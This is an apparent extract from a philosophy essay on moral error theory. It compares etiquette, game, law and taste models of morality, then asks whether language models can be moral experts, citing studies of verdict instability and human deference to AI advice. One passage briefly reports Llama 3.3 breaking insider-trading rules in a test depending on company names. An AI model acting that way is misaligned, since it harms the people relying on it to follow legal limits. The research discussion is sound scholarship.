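We can try out each row on a single case. Maya has promised to look after her sister's children at ten o'clock so her sister can go to a job interview. At half past nine, on a country road with no phone signal, she meets a man whose car has broken down. His wife is dying in a hospital an hour away, and no other car has passed. If Maya drives him there, her sister will miss the interview.

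### What the neighbours expect

An expert on the customs of Maya's town could tell her how people will react. Perhaps everyone there excuses a broken promise when someone is dying, and her sister would be embarrassed to complain. This is worth knowing because breaking a promise does harm partly by disappointing people who relied on it, and customs affect what they rely on.

But suppose the man is an outsider, and the townspeople think nobody owes outsiders anything. On the etiquette model, Maya should drive on. If she says that the town is heartless, the expert can reply only that she has misunderstood the custom or that other towns have different ones. An opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society would be in the same position as a guest who insists on putting the water glass on the wrong side.

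The model would work better in a small society where everyone accepts the same code, such as the one Finlay describes. Its members argue about whether an act meets the code and sometimes knowingly break it, but they rarely discuss morals with outsiders.

When people from different societies meet, the etiquette model makes their moral arguments look confused. Finlay repeats George Santayana's story of a German woman who said that the English call it "bread" and the French call it "pain", but that it really is "Brod". Two people arguing about whether to help outsiders would be making her mistake if each were only reporting a local custom. That is hard to believe when one wants to leave an injured outsider at the roadside and the other wants to drive him to hospital.

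### Playing for different aims

On the games model, Maya needs to know her aim. If it is to prevent as much suffering as possible, she has to estimate how long the man's wife will live, whether the employer would arrange another interview, and what would happen to the children in the meantime. These are questions of fact, and someone with more experience of hospitals and employers may answer them better.

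This model also allows for some criticism of whole societies. If parents everywhere beat their children to make them honest, and beating in fact makes them better liars, all the parents are wrong by their own standards. Foot's volunteers could be wrong in this way about how to relieve a famine.

But chess players agree that the aim is checkmate, and there is no such agreement about morality. Someone who thinks that a promise binds whatever the consequences rejects Maya's aim rather than pursuing it badly. Saying that the aim of morality is cooperation doesn't help much, because we would have to decide who is to cooperate. The people in Maya's town may cooperate very well by keeping promises to one another and ignoring outsiders. As with chess and schmess, skill in pursuing an aim doesn't settle which aim to have.

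Most people also have several moral aims, which can conflict. Maya may want both to relieve suffering and to be someone her family can rely on. A chess player who had to balance winning against making beautiful moves would have the same difficulty, and the rules of chess would not help her decide.

Still, the games model handles disagreement better than the etiquette model does. People from two cultures can disagree about a case if both judge it by what promotes social harmony, one of Finlay's ends, because there is a single fact about which choice promotes harmony. They cannot disagree in this way if one judges by harmony and the other by obedience to God.

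### Morality has no statute book

Suppose Maya reasons like a lawyer. She starts with the rule that people should keep their promises, then remembers that her family makes an exception for emergencies. Last year her sister missed their mother's birthday dinner because she had stopped to help at a road accident, and nobody blamed her. But the accident victim was bleeding, whereas the man on the road is only at risk of missing his wife's last hours. Whether that counts as an emergency depends on what the exception is for. If it is for cases where a stranger urgently needs help that nobody else can give, it covers him too.

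In much moral argument, people compare cases, ask what a rule is for, and object when someone excuses in himself what he condemns in others. An adviser who does this well would be a better judge than one who only knows a list of duties.

People can also criticise a whole society in this way. In 1852 the former slave Frederick Douglass told an American audience that the nation was violating the principles of its own Declaration of Independence. He was right, just as the Canadian court was right that Manitoba had been breaking its own constitution for ninety years. But if Americans had never accepted any such principles, Douglass would have had nothing to appeal to under the law model.

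The main weakness of the model is that morality has no rule of recognition. British judges all look to Acts of Parliament, but Maya might consult the Bible, her conscience, a declaration of human rights or her grandmother's sayings, and no practice of officials determines which of them counts. Finlay observes that no group is generally recognised as having moral authority and that people use moral words without deferring to anyone else's usage. Hart himself thought that morality differs from law in that nobody can change it by enactment, so a legislature can ban smoking in restaurants but can't make lying morally right.

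Some communities do have agreed sources. An Orthodox Jew who asks whether to keep a promise can consult texts and rabbis whose authority his community accepts, and a Catholic friend who has studied those texts could advise him. The law model fits moral judgment within such communities quite well. But it won't settle an argument between him and Maya, and an error theorist, as we saw, can't use Dworkin's theory to settle it.

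Law can punish people who reject it, while morality relies on blame. Joyce thinks blaming someone implies that he ignored reasons that had authority over him. Finlay replies that people often ignore such reasons without deserving blame, as when they neglect their own interests. He suggests that we blame people when their bad character makes them act against things that matter to *us*. On this account, we can blame Manson without supposing that he had any reason to behave differently, although our blame may mean nothing to him.

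### How much feeling do people share?

On the taste model, the right choice is the one that attentive, experienced and unprejudiced people would approve of if they knew all about the case. A good adviser would help Maya notice that her sister has been out of work for two years and has already told the children about the job, and that the man has stopped looking at his watch because he thinks it is too late. The adviser would also help her notice that she has been annoyed with her sister all week and may be glad of an excuse to let her down. Maya would still have to respond to all this for herself, as the guests did when they tasted the wine again.

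This model leaves the most room for criticising a whole society. If the townspeople despise outsiders because they have never talked to one, their feelings are no better informed than those of a wine drinker who has only read the price list. Maya can say they are all wrong, and mean that they would feel differently if they knew more. If she and her sister disagree, one of them may have overlooked something the other can point out.

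If they still disagree after that, the difference may be blameless in Hume's sense. One careful person might take the man to the hospital and another might keep her promise. Calling the difference blameless seems reasonable in Maya's case, since few people would condemn her for either choice, but it would be terrible to say the same about someone who enjoyed watching the man's distress.

How well the taste model fits depends on how much of our feeling about right and wrong would survive fuller information, and how much of it we share. Finlay points out that we rarely meet anyone who shares none of our values. Opponents of abortion, for example, usually argue that a fetus is an innocent person and take for granted that their hearers object to killing innocent people. Arguments against racism often try to show that people of different races don't differ in any important way. Both kinds of argument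 assume that the two sides would feel alike if they agreed about the facts.

This is some evidence that people share moral feelings, but people also tend to avoid arguing with those who don't share theirs. Finlay half-seriously suggests that so many error theorists come from Australia and New Zealand because these countries have immigrants from many backgrounds, so people there more often meet someone with a very different moral outlook.

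Thinking carefully may not be enough to correct a feeling either. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes someone raised among white supremacists. When she reflects on what they taught her, she relies on other beliefs she learned from them, so their teaching may survive her reflection. Hume would tell her to compare more people and drop her prejudices. We can check whether she has met the people she despises and whether her beliefs about them are true. Many racists would fail both tests. But if a racist knew all the facts and still felt contempt, the taste model would give us no further way to show that he was mistaken.

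If there are no moral facts, taste seems to me the closest of the four models to moral judgment. The etiquette model has no real place for someone who criticizes the whole society. The games model needs an aim that everyone has already accepted, and the law model needs an accepted set of sources, but in moral disputes people argue about these too. The taste model depends on an agreement in feeling that may be incomplete, but it doesn't require anyone to have settled the matter in advance.

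### Moral philosophers still disagree

If there were anything to be good at in moral judgment, we might expect the people who study it to agree more than they do. Leiter, who defended legal positivism against Dworkin, has also defended an argument of Nietzsche's from this lack of agreement. According to Singh's *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (2020), Leiter calls it the "single most important and embarrassing fact" about two thousand years of moral philosophy, and he thinks the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts.

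Singh cites a survey, published in 2014, of 1,972 professional philosophers' views on the main theories of right action. About 26% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and rules, and 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Another 18% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 32% gave other answers.

The argument is about objective facts, which error theorists already reject, but the disagreement is also awkward for three of the four models. If moral judgment were like chess, the experts should by now have discovered which moves work. If it were like law, they should agree about clear cases and the sources that settle them. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, so it is no use if they don't reach one. The etiquette model is the exception, because moral philosophers don't generally study local customs and so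 wouldn't be the experts.

The survey asked about theories, though, and philosophers who disagree about theories still agree about many cases. A deontologist and a consequentialist might both tell Maya to drive the man to the hospital but disagree about why. Nietzsche was struck that people who shared so many judgments could differ so much about their foundations. Their agreement about cases fits Hume's view that verdicts on poetry last longer than theories do.

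Philosophers disagree nearly as much about other questions. In the same survey, the most popular answer got at least half the votes on only 14 of 30 questions. Singh argues that if disagreement shows that there are no moral facts, it also shows that there are no facts about the nature of morality, since philosophers disagree about that too. Then it wouldn't be a fact that there are no moral facts. David Brink pointed out that astronomers once disagreed deeply about black holes, but nobody concluded that there was no truth about them.

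This is a good reply to Leiter's inference, but it doesn't show that philosophers are good moral judges. Singh cites a 2017 paper in which Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis argue that philosophers, like everyone else, often look for reasons to support a conclusion they already favour. If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from bad judging, and better judges might agree more.

The disagreement also matters less if we want advice from experts rather than instructions. Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify because we can't check moral advice as we check a weather forecast. That is a serious problem for anyone who intends to accept an expert's word without question. Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions along with our other evidence, as a jury does when each side calls its own expert. Even if we can't tell who is right, we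 can ask who explains the issue more clearly and who listens to our concerns. Two people who disagree about abortion may agree that it matters whether a fetus is a person, and either could help a listener understand the question.

Lackey's proposal suits an error theorist because an adviser can be useful even if there are no moral truths to report. But a manipulative person may also listen well and explain things clearly. Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable, and an error theorist needs one of the four models, or something like them, to explain what the adviser would be reliable about.

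### If a model fits, are moral claims true?

If the taste model fits moral judgment very well, it would be natural to call "Maya shouldn't leave the man at the roadside" true, because careful and well-informed people would disapprove if she did. If so, some moral claims are true, and error theory is false.

Finlay also thinks that some moral claims are true. He disagrees with Joyce about what these claims mean, but not about what the world contains. He compares them to an ancient sailor's remark that one ship has drifted while another, at anchor, has stayed still. The sailor may believe in absolute motion, which doesn't exist, but his remark was true. He only needed to notice that one ship had changed position relative to the other and to the land, and he did. Finlay thinks that people who call a murder wrong are likewise responding to something real, namely that it violates certain standards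 or defeats certain ends.

The objection is harder to answer because Joyce doesn't reject every kind of "should". *The tale of a moderate normative skeptic* argues that philosophers can use the kinds he accepts to build close approximations to morality. That would be a reason to revise our moral views rather than conclude that all moral claims are untrue.

An error theorist can reply that what moral claims mean now is a separate question from what we could use in their place. Lutz explains the difference with the word "God". Many believers think that God gave Moses the Ten Commandments, but a perfectly good and all-powerful creator who had not done so would still be God, whereas a creator who wasn't good would not be. Similarly, an error theorist thinks that nothing can be morally wrong unless everyone has a reason to avoid it. If no such reasons exist, nothing is morally wrong, but some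 acts may still have all the other features that we associate with wrongness. Lutz calls the idea of such an act a "salvaged concept".

Lutz illustrates its use with a scavenger hunt for shapes with four equal sides. Steve's partner, Rhonda, can't remember what a rhombus is, so when Steve sees one he says "There's a square." This is false, but it gets them the shape they need. An error theorist who tells Maya that it would be wrong to leave the man may be speaking the same way. Lutz admits that this can mislead people who think the theorist means more than she does.

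So a good fit between morality and the taste model doesn't by itself refute error theory, since it may show that we have found a good replacement. But the reply doesn't show that error theorists are right about what moral claims mean now, and Finlay has another argument on that point. Joyce tests whether a belief is essential to a practice partly by asking whether the practice would still serve its purpose without it. Talk of witches would not serve its purpose without belief in magic, because its whole point was to pick out women with magical powers. But Joyce recommends keeping moral talk as a fiction, because he thinks it would still be useful. Finlay infers that absolute authority can't have been the whole point of moral talk. Joyce could answer that people talk about morality to describe special facts, even if the talk is also useful for other reasons. Finlay anticipates this answer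 and doubts that describing such facts was ever the purpose.

Other critics think the replacement is too little like morality. Jaquet, in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, argues that people who replace moral judgments with attitudes, or with beliefs about non-moral facts, have abolished morality. Probably only a decision about how strictly to use the word "morality" could show that either he or Finlay is wrong. In *Metaethical pluralism* Joyce himself suggests that naturalism, which finds moral facts in the natural world, and moral scepticism may both be permissible positions. That is close to Lewis's view that the choice is a matter of temperament. Lillehammer disagrees with Lewis because he thinks how we should talk about values is itself partly a moral question. An error theorist can't accept that as it stands, but she can still ask how each way of talking would affect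 things she cares about.

The answer may also depend on where the supposed error lies. According to *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality (2025)*, one argument in Joyce's newer book is that moral facts require people to be morally responsible for what they do, and nobody is. Even if that is right, Maya could still ask which choice a well-informed person would approve of, but it would be harder to justify blaming her afterwards.

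### Mixing the models

Moral judgment may also be a mixture, as etiquette and law are. Van Gorkum describes a view on which different parts of moral talk involve different commitments, so no single account fits all of it. Critics object that this view cannot explain how people disagree. If Maya means that custom allows her to break her promise, and her sister means that breaking it will cause more suffering, both may be right, so they may not be disagreeing.

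Mixing the models within a single judgment avoids some of this difficulty. Maya can use her knowledge of custom to predict how her sister will take the news, and her knowledge of hospitals to estimate whether the man will arrive in time. She can compare the case with last year's accident to check that she isn't making an exception for herself. Then she has to weigh all this, and the taste model seems the best guide for doing so.

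A mixed model could fit any judgment, because we could appeal to custom whenever we agreed with our neighbours and to finer feelings whenever we didn't. To prevent this, we have to say what happens when the parts conflict. If custom always took priority, nobody could criticise a cruel custom, and if a single aim always did, we would again have to ask who chose it. It seems better to let the responses of careful and well-informed people decide which customs to keep and which aims to pursue. Comparing cases would then check those responses. If Maya was furious when a stranger left *her* at the roadside, she needs to find a real difference between the two cases before she drives past the man.

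The mixed model still provides no reason that would move someone who knows all the facts and doesn't care about the man. Maya can disagree with such a person in the sense that she wants the man driven to hospital and he doesn't, and they can't both get their way. Lutz, following the philosopher Charles Stevenson, thinks this is enough disagreement for most everyday purposes. She can also demand that he share her standard, as Finlay thinks people often do when they leave it unstated. The demand may work, since some people change when others insist, but their changing isn't evidence that they had a reason to.

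Some parts of a mixed judgment are also easier to check than others. If Maya asked two advisers, we could find out later which had correctly predicted her sister's reaction and the man's chances of arriving in time. If they disagreed only about how much the promise should count, we could look for something one of them had missed, or for a similar case in which one had judged differently. If we found neither, there might be nothing left to check.

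## On which of these models could an AI be the moral expert?

Suppose Maya's phone works after all. Before deciding about the man at the roadside, she types the whole story into a language model, which advises her to drive him to the hospital and ring her sister on the way. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible and a machine could have it. It adds that this assumption still needs examining, alongside the debate about what moral claims are. If error theory is true, whether Maya has received an expert's advice depends on which of the four fields morality resembles.

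### Whose customs?

On the etiquette model, the machine has to know what the people around Maya expect of her, but it doesn't need to share those expectations or care about them. People write a lot about what they expect of one another, so this should be the easiest of the four demands for a language model to meet. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that the correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

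AI models seem to do worse on harder cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, each judged by many people. The models' verdicts resembled people's where most people agreed, but much less so where people disagreed, which is presumably where they most want advice. The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Ten values accounted for 81.6% of those they mentioned, against 35.2% for people.

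On the etiquette model, these are mistakes of fact, because the machine describes a community as more uniform than it is. If half of Maya's town would forgive her for breaking her promise and half would not, an expert on its customs should tell her so.

The machine also has to know which community Maya lives in. The philosopher Joshua May and colleagues wrote a recent *Nature* paper on testing machines for moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, they think norms vary so much between cultures that each may need its own test. Maya's neighbours may never have written down what they think of outsiders. A model trained on other people's forums would then get the town's norms wrong, though it could learn them if someone asked the townspeople.

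### Whose aim?

On the games model, a machine could surpass every human adviser once people had agreed on an aim, as chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. Suppose a hospital decided that donated organs should go wherever they would add the most years of life. A program could compare its forecasts with how long patients lived, and might in time choose better than the doctors. But people often disagree about the aim itself, such as whether a young patient should come before one who has waited longer, and survival records would not correct a program that had the wrong aim.

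Language models don't reliably keep the same aim either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found in *A moral Turing test* that two older models were no more utilitarian than human participants, and that one was less so when the dilemma involved harming somebody directly. None of these models is current, so the results are weak evidence of what today's systems would advise, but they do suggest that an update can change the aim behind the advice.

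### Advising and ruling

Under the law model, a machine that advises must meet different requirements from one that issues rulings. In Raz's example, a Catholic advises his Orthodox Jewish friend on what Jewish law requires without accepting that law himself. A machine could advise in the same way, so having no moral point of view of its own needn't disqualify it.

An early system called MedEthEx worked somewhat like this. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly four duties applied: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then marked the response she thought right. The program looked for a rule that fitted all her answers and used it to predict what she would say about new cases.

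MedEthEx needed one right answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. It was like a Catholic who had studied the opinions of only one rabbi. Such a person can help people who already accept that rabbi's authority, but Maya has no agreed source that she or a machine could study.

Letting a machine give final rulings is a bigger step. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving the decision to a machine can be an injustice, even if human experts agree that the machine is right. On this view, respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. An error theorist can't accept that this is an injustice in the ordinary moral sense, but she can accept that people may want someone to answer to them for what happens. On the law model, a community could adopt a rule that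 a person must decide such cases, and a machine's ruling would then have no force, however accurate.

Even if a community wanted machines to rule, Hart's account would still require people to accept the machines' rulings as a standard. If nobody did, the rulings would be only predictions or suggestions.

### The same quarrel in other words

Lawyers are supposed to treat like cases alike, and we would distrust one whose advice depended on whether the client wrote "I" or "he". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests models for this kind of consistency, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways, keeping the central conflict, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) were asked who was to blame.

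Small edits to a post, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. The models contradicted themselves about as often when they saw an unchanged post again, so this is little evidence that the edits mattered. Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Verdicts that nobody was at fault, or that everybody was, changed much more often than verdicts that blamed the other person.

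In one post, a man's girlfriend often becomes very anxious after drinking caffeine. She asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four blamed him. The new verdict may be defensible, because a man who sounds so sure of himself may have sounded that way to his girlfriend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changes of this kind may add evidence. A new verdict is harder to defend when the only change is who tells the story.

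The way the researchers asked also affected the verdicts. When models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When models got only the story, with no instruction to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice, and they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases instead of 38.2%. That comparison is less certain, because another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered the way of asking.

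*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a much larger swing in a scenario about insider trading. Llama 3.3 70B never broke the rules with some company names and broke them 88.7% of the time with others. Some models refused to break the rules in any version. The paper leaves open whether these models would be as cautious in dilemmas unlike those in their training.

Some results are steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models questions such as whether they would first deal with an unframed watercolour on a bench or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The models' tendency to put the living creature first held up across 262 reworded questions, though the paper doesn't claim that it would survive every rewording. A steady answer can also be a bad one, since the rain will hurt the painting more than the dog.

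These experiments compare AI models with themselves, so they don't show that people would be steadier, and ethicists are also affected by wording. But unsteadiness is a fault on all four models of morality. A chess position is the same whoever describes it, and a critic who sides with whoever is telling the story is prejudiced. On the etiquette model, the way a person tells a story may be part of what the neighbours would react to, which would excuse some of the changed verdicts but not those caused by rearranging the instructions.

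### Better than the Ethicist?

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, chose twenty of these dilemmas, all published after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They had GPT-4 answer the dilemmas too, after showing it one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. The 187 judges were 100 online participants, 69 business students and 18 experts (academics, pastors and a rabbi). They didn't know who had written which answer.

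Some judges rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly. Others chose between the two answers and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants picked it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%, but the experts' and students' preferences could be due to chance.

Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of the 642 people in a second experiment said they would rather get it from a human expert. After reading both answers, 53.2% of those who knew the sources chose Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who didn't.

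Other studies find that people rate language models highly on moral questions. According to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that people judged a language model's advice more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of undergraduates and judged GPT-4's more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes these ratings to style.

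People's beliefs about the source also affect how they respond. Garcia and colleagues showed people moral judgments and reasons written by humans or by GPT-3.5 models. People agreed less with those they thought a machine had written. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they preferred the machines' answers, though they tended to think the answers they found acceptable came from humans.

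If morality is like etiquette, such ratings are fairly good evidence of moral expertise, because what people in a community accept is the standard, although readers from elsewhere may not accept the same things as Maya's neighbours. If it is like a game, they are poor evidence, because the raters never saw what happened to anyone who took the advice. On the law model, approval from academics and clergy would count for more if they worked from the same sources, but a rabbi and a philosopher need not. On the taste model, the ratings' weight depends on whether the raters have the traits of true judges. The experts are the most likely to have them, and they were nearly evenly divided. Perhaps the two sets of answers were close in merit, which is when Hume thought we could call tastes equal.

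May and his co-authors distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. They want tests that vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent judge should take the party into account but ignore whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. May doesn't think any current system is competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

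An error theorist can use this distinction, but she has to say what makes a detail matter. On the taste model, a detail matters if noticing it would change how attentive and unprejudiced people feel about the case.

### Predicting true judges and being one

A language model could plausibly have some of the traits that Hume expected of a true judge. It has been trained on more descriptions of quarrels than any person could read, which gives it plenty of material for comparison. It can follow an argument, and it has no personal stake in the quarrels it judges. Hume's friend Adam Smith thought we should judge our conduct by how an impartial spectator would feel about it. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes that a machine could help play that part because it can take in more than we can. But the changed verdicts on Reddit posts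 show that having no interests of one's own isn't enough to make a judge impartial.

But Hume's judges also feel something. In a passage quoted in a University of Oxford (2011) lecture, he says that reason gives us knowledge of truth and falsehood, while taste gives "the sentiment of beauty and deformity, vice and virtue". If language models have no feelings at all, it seems that they can only predict the true judges' joint verdict and have no verdict of their own to add to it.

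If the taste model is right, a machine without feelings could be an expert on the moral standard but could not help to set it. It would be like a wine chemist who has lost her senses of taste and smell, and who analyses each wine and compares it with records of what a panel of the best tasters has liked. She might predict the panel's verdict better than any single member could, because tasters have off days. But if she predicts that the panel will dislike a wine, and they try it again with full attention and still like it, her prediction has to change. And if chemists like her replaced every member of the panel, there would be no verdict left to predict.

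One reply is that a judge doesn't need feelings in the full sense. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that being a person, for political purposes, doesn't require sentience, the capacity to have experiences. One of the abilities it discusses is an effective desire to act on principles of justice. Some philosophers think that desiring something is just being disposed to act in certain ways. Approval might be similar, so that a machine would approve of an act if it steadily recommended, defended and helped with such acts. The paper doesn't claim that any present system clearly has the abilities it discusses. Steadiness is also a problem for the models in the Reddit study, since a model that excuses the boyfriend in one telling and blames him in another has no settled approval to contribute.

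Even a steady machine might be the wrong sort of judge. Maya cares what the true judges feel because they are people like her who have noticed more, so their feelings are a clue to what she would feel if she noticed it too. A machine's tendencies come from its training. If its makers had trained it to put contracts before strangers, its approval would be evidence about them rather than about what she would feel.

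A better reply is that predicting people's responses may be enough for expertise. On the version of the taste model that suits an error theorist, "Maya shouldn't leave the man" is a claim about how certain people would respond, and someone can know it is true without responding that way. A nurse at the end of a double shift, for example, may be too tired to feel anything about a patient's story and still know that his daughter has treated him badly. By Goldman's definition, the chemist is an expert on which wines are better, and a machine could likewise be an expert on which acts are better.

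A machine would have to predict the opinions of true judges, which is difficult because most of the people whose words it is trained on aren't true judges. A model trained only on the newspapers of a slave-owning society might predict very accurately what their readers thought of slavery. To predict a true judge's opinion, it would have to work out how those readers would have felt if they had known enslaved people well and listened to them. Memoirs and letters could help, because they often describe how people changed their minds, and a model could learn from them which discoveries change people's feelings.

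We could even test an AI's predictions about how people's moral attitudes would change. If it predicted that the people in Maya's town would stop despising outsiders after working beside them for a month, someone could arrange that month of work and see whether they did. The test would take longer than playing out a chess position, and it couldn't be run on people who are dead. But it would check predictions that a survey of present opinion can't, and the AI would not need feelings to pass.

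### Does the difference matter to someone who wants advice?

If Maya only wants to know how careful people would see her choice, and the machine predicts this reliably, it needn't matter to her whether the machine feels anything. Similarly, a diner has no reason to send back a good wine because a chemist chose it. The machine's feelings may not matter either if it reminds her that her sister has been out of work for two years, because she can then feel how important that is for herself.

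This second use of advice depends on her thinking about what the machine points out. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people do this. In the first, 189 people in Britain read everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to your uncle for $200. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice moved people's answers about as much when it was attributed to ChatGPT as when it was attributed to a philosopher with a doctorate, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

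In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an "AdviceAI" their own questions. It gave half of them useless answers. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. The people who got useless answers noticed and rated it poorly, but its later advice about a dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

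The third experiment advised all 663 people to take the selfish option but varied the reasons. Some read sensible reasons, some read only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest read the absurd argument that laptops become sentient and might resent a low price. The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did, while the absurd ones pushed them toward the unselfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the advice as long as it seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports the same pattern for a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five.

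It isn't much comfort that the machine only points things out and leaves Maya to judge, because she may well take the verdict and ignore the reasons. She then needs the verdict to be reliable, and she can't easily tell that the same model might have answered differently if she had told the story another way.

A predictor's lack of feeling matters more in a case unlike any on record. When rabbis first had to decide about electric light, nobody could look up how earlier judges had responded to it. A true judge can respond to something new, while a predictor has to guess from older cases and wait to find out whether the guess was right.

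Some people also want more from an adviser than a correct answer. Terwiesch, who helped run the Ethicist study, asks in Knowledge at Wharton, "How can a computer that has never been alive relate to the human struggle?" *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that users may be reluctant to leave moral decisions to a system they believe can't fully think and feel. Priya might prefer her old friend for this reason, or because he would be ashamed of having advised her badly. But much of the reluctance in the Ethicist study disappeared once people read the advice, so its quality seems to have mattered more to many of them than its source.

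### When everyone asks the same judge

In fields whose standards people create, a judge whom everyone consults may change what she is judging, whereas a geologist can't change a mountain's age by announcing it, however many people believe her.

Suppose that everyone who gets a formal invitation asks the same language model how to reply, and its answer is that nobody replies in the third person any more, which is false. The guests all write "see you Saturday" instead, and after a few years hosts expect nothing else. The model's answer has become correct because people followed it, so nobody can detect the original mistake by looking at current practice.

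The other three models are exposed to this in different ways. A chess program's bad moves would still be bad if everyone played them, though on the games model a popular machine might gradually change which aim people pursue. Courts change the law openly when they set precedents, and other judges can object. A chatbot that privately gives a million people the same answer may have a similar effect even though nobody has made a ruling.

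The taste model is less safe than it first seems. Its standard is how people *would* respond if they were attentive and well informed, which may not change when their actual opinions do, but we find out how people would respond mostly by looking at how they do. Hume trusted the verdict on Homer because readers had reached it under very different conditions. If they had all asked the same critic first, he could have learned little from their agreement beyond the critic's opinion. And if people learned from childhood to notice only what an AI pointed out, even how they would respond when well informed might change.

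The effect could also reinforce itself. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* conjectures that if ChatGPT picks up its users' moral leanings, it will probably strengthen them by giving advice that reflects them. Later models might then learn from what those users write. Since models draw on fewer values than people do, the range of considerations people mention could shrink.

The experiments support only the first step of this story, that a machine's advice can change people's moral answers. In the third laptop experiment, the bare recommendation moved answers by about seven points on a 100-point scale. People answered straight after reading the advice, so this doesn't show that they would treat their uncles differently a year later, or expect others to. Landes and colleagues mention a study in which talking to ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by a fifth,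 and the reduction was still there two months later. But those were beliefs about facts, and a custom changes only when people also come to expect something different of one another.

Wine tasters on a panel can protect their independence by writing down their scores before anybody speaks. People could likewise make up their minds about a moral question before they consult an AI. Researchers could then check whether the AI was still a good judge of a community's morals by comparing its answers with the judgments people had made on their own. If everybody had asked the AI first, a close match might show only that they had taken its advice.
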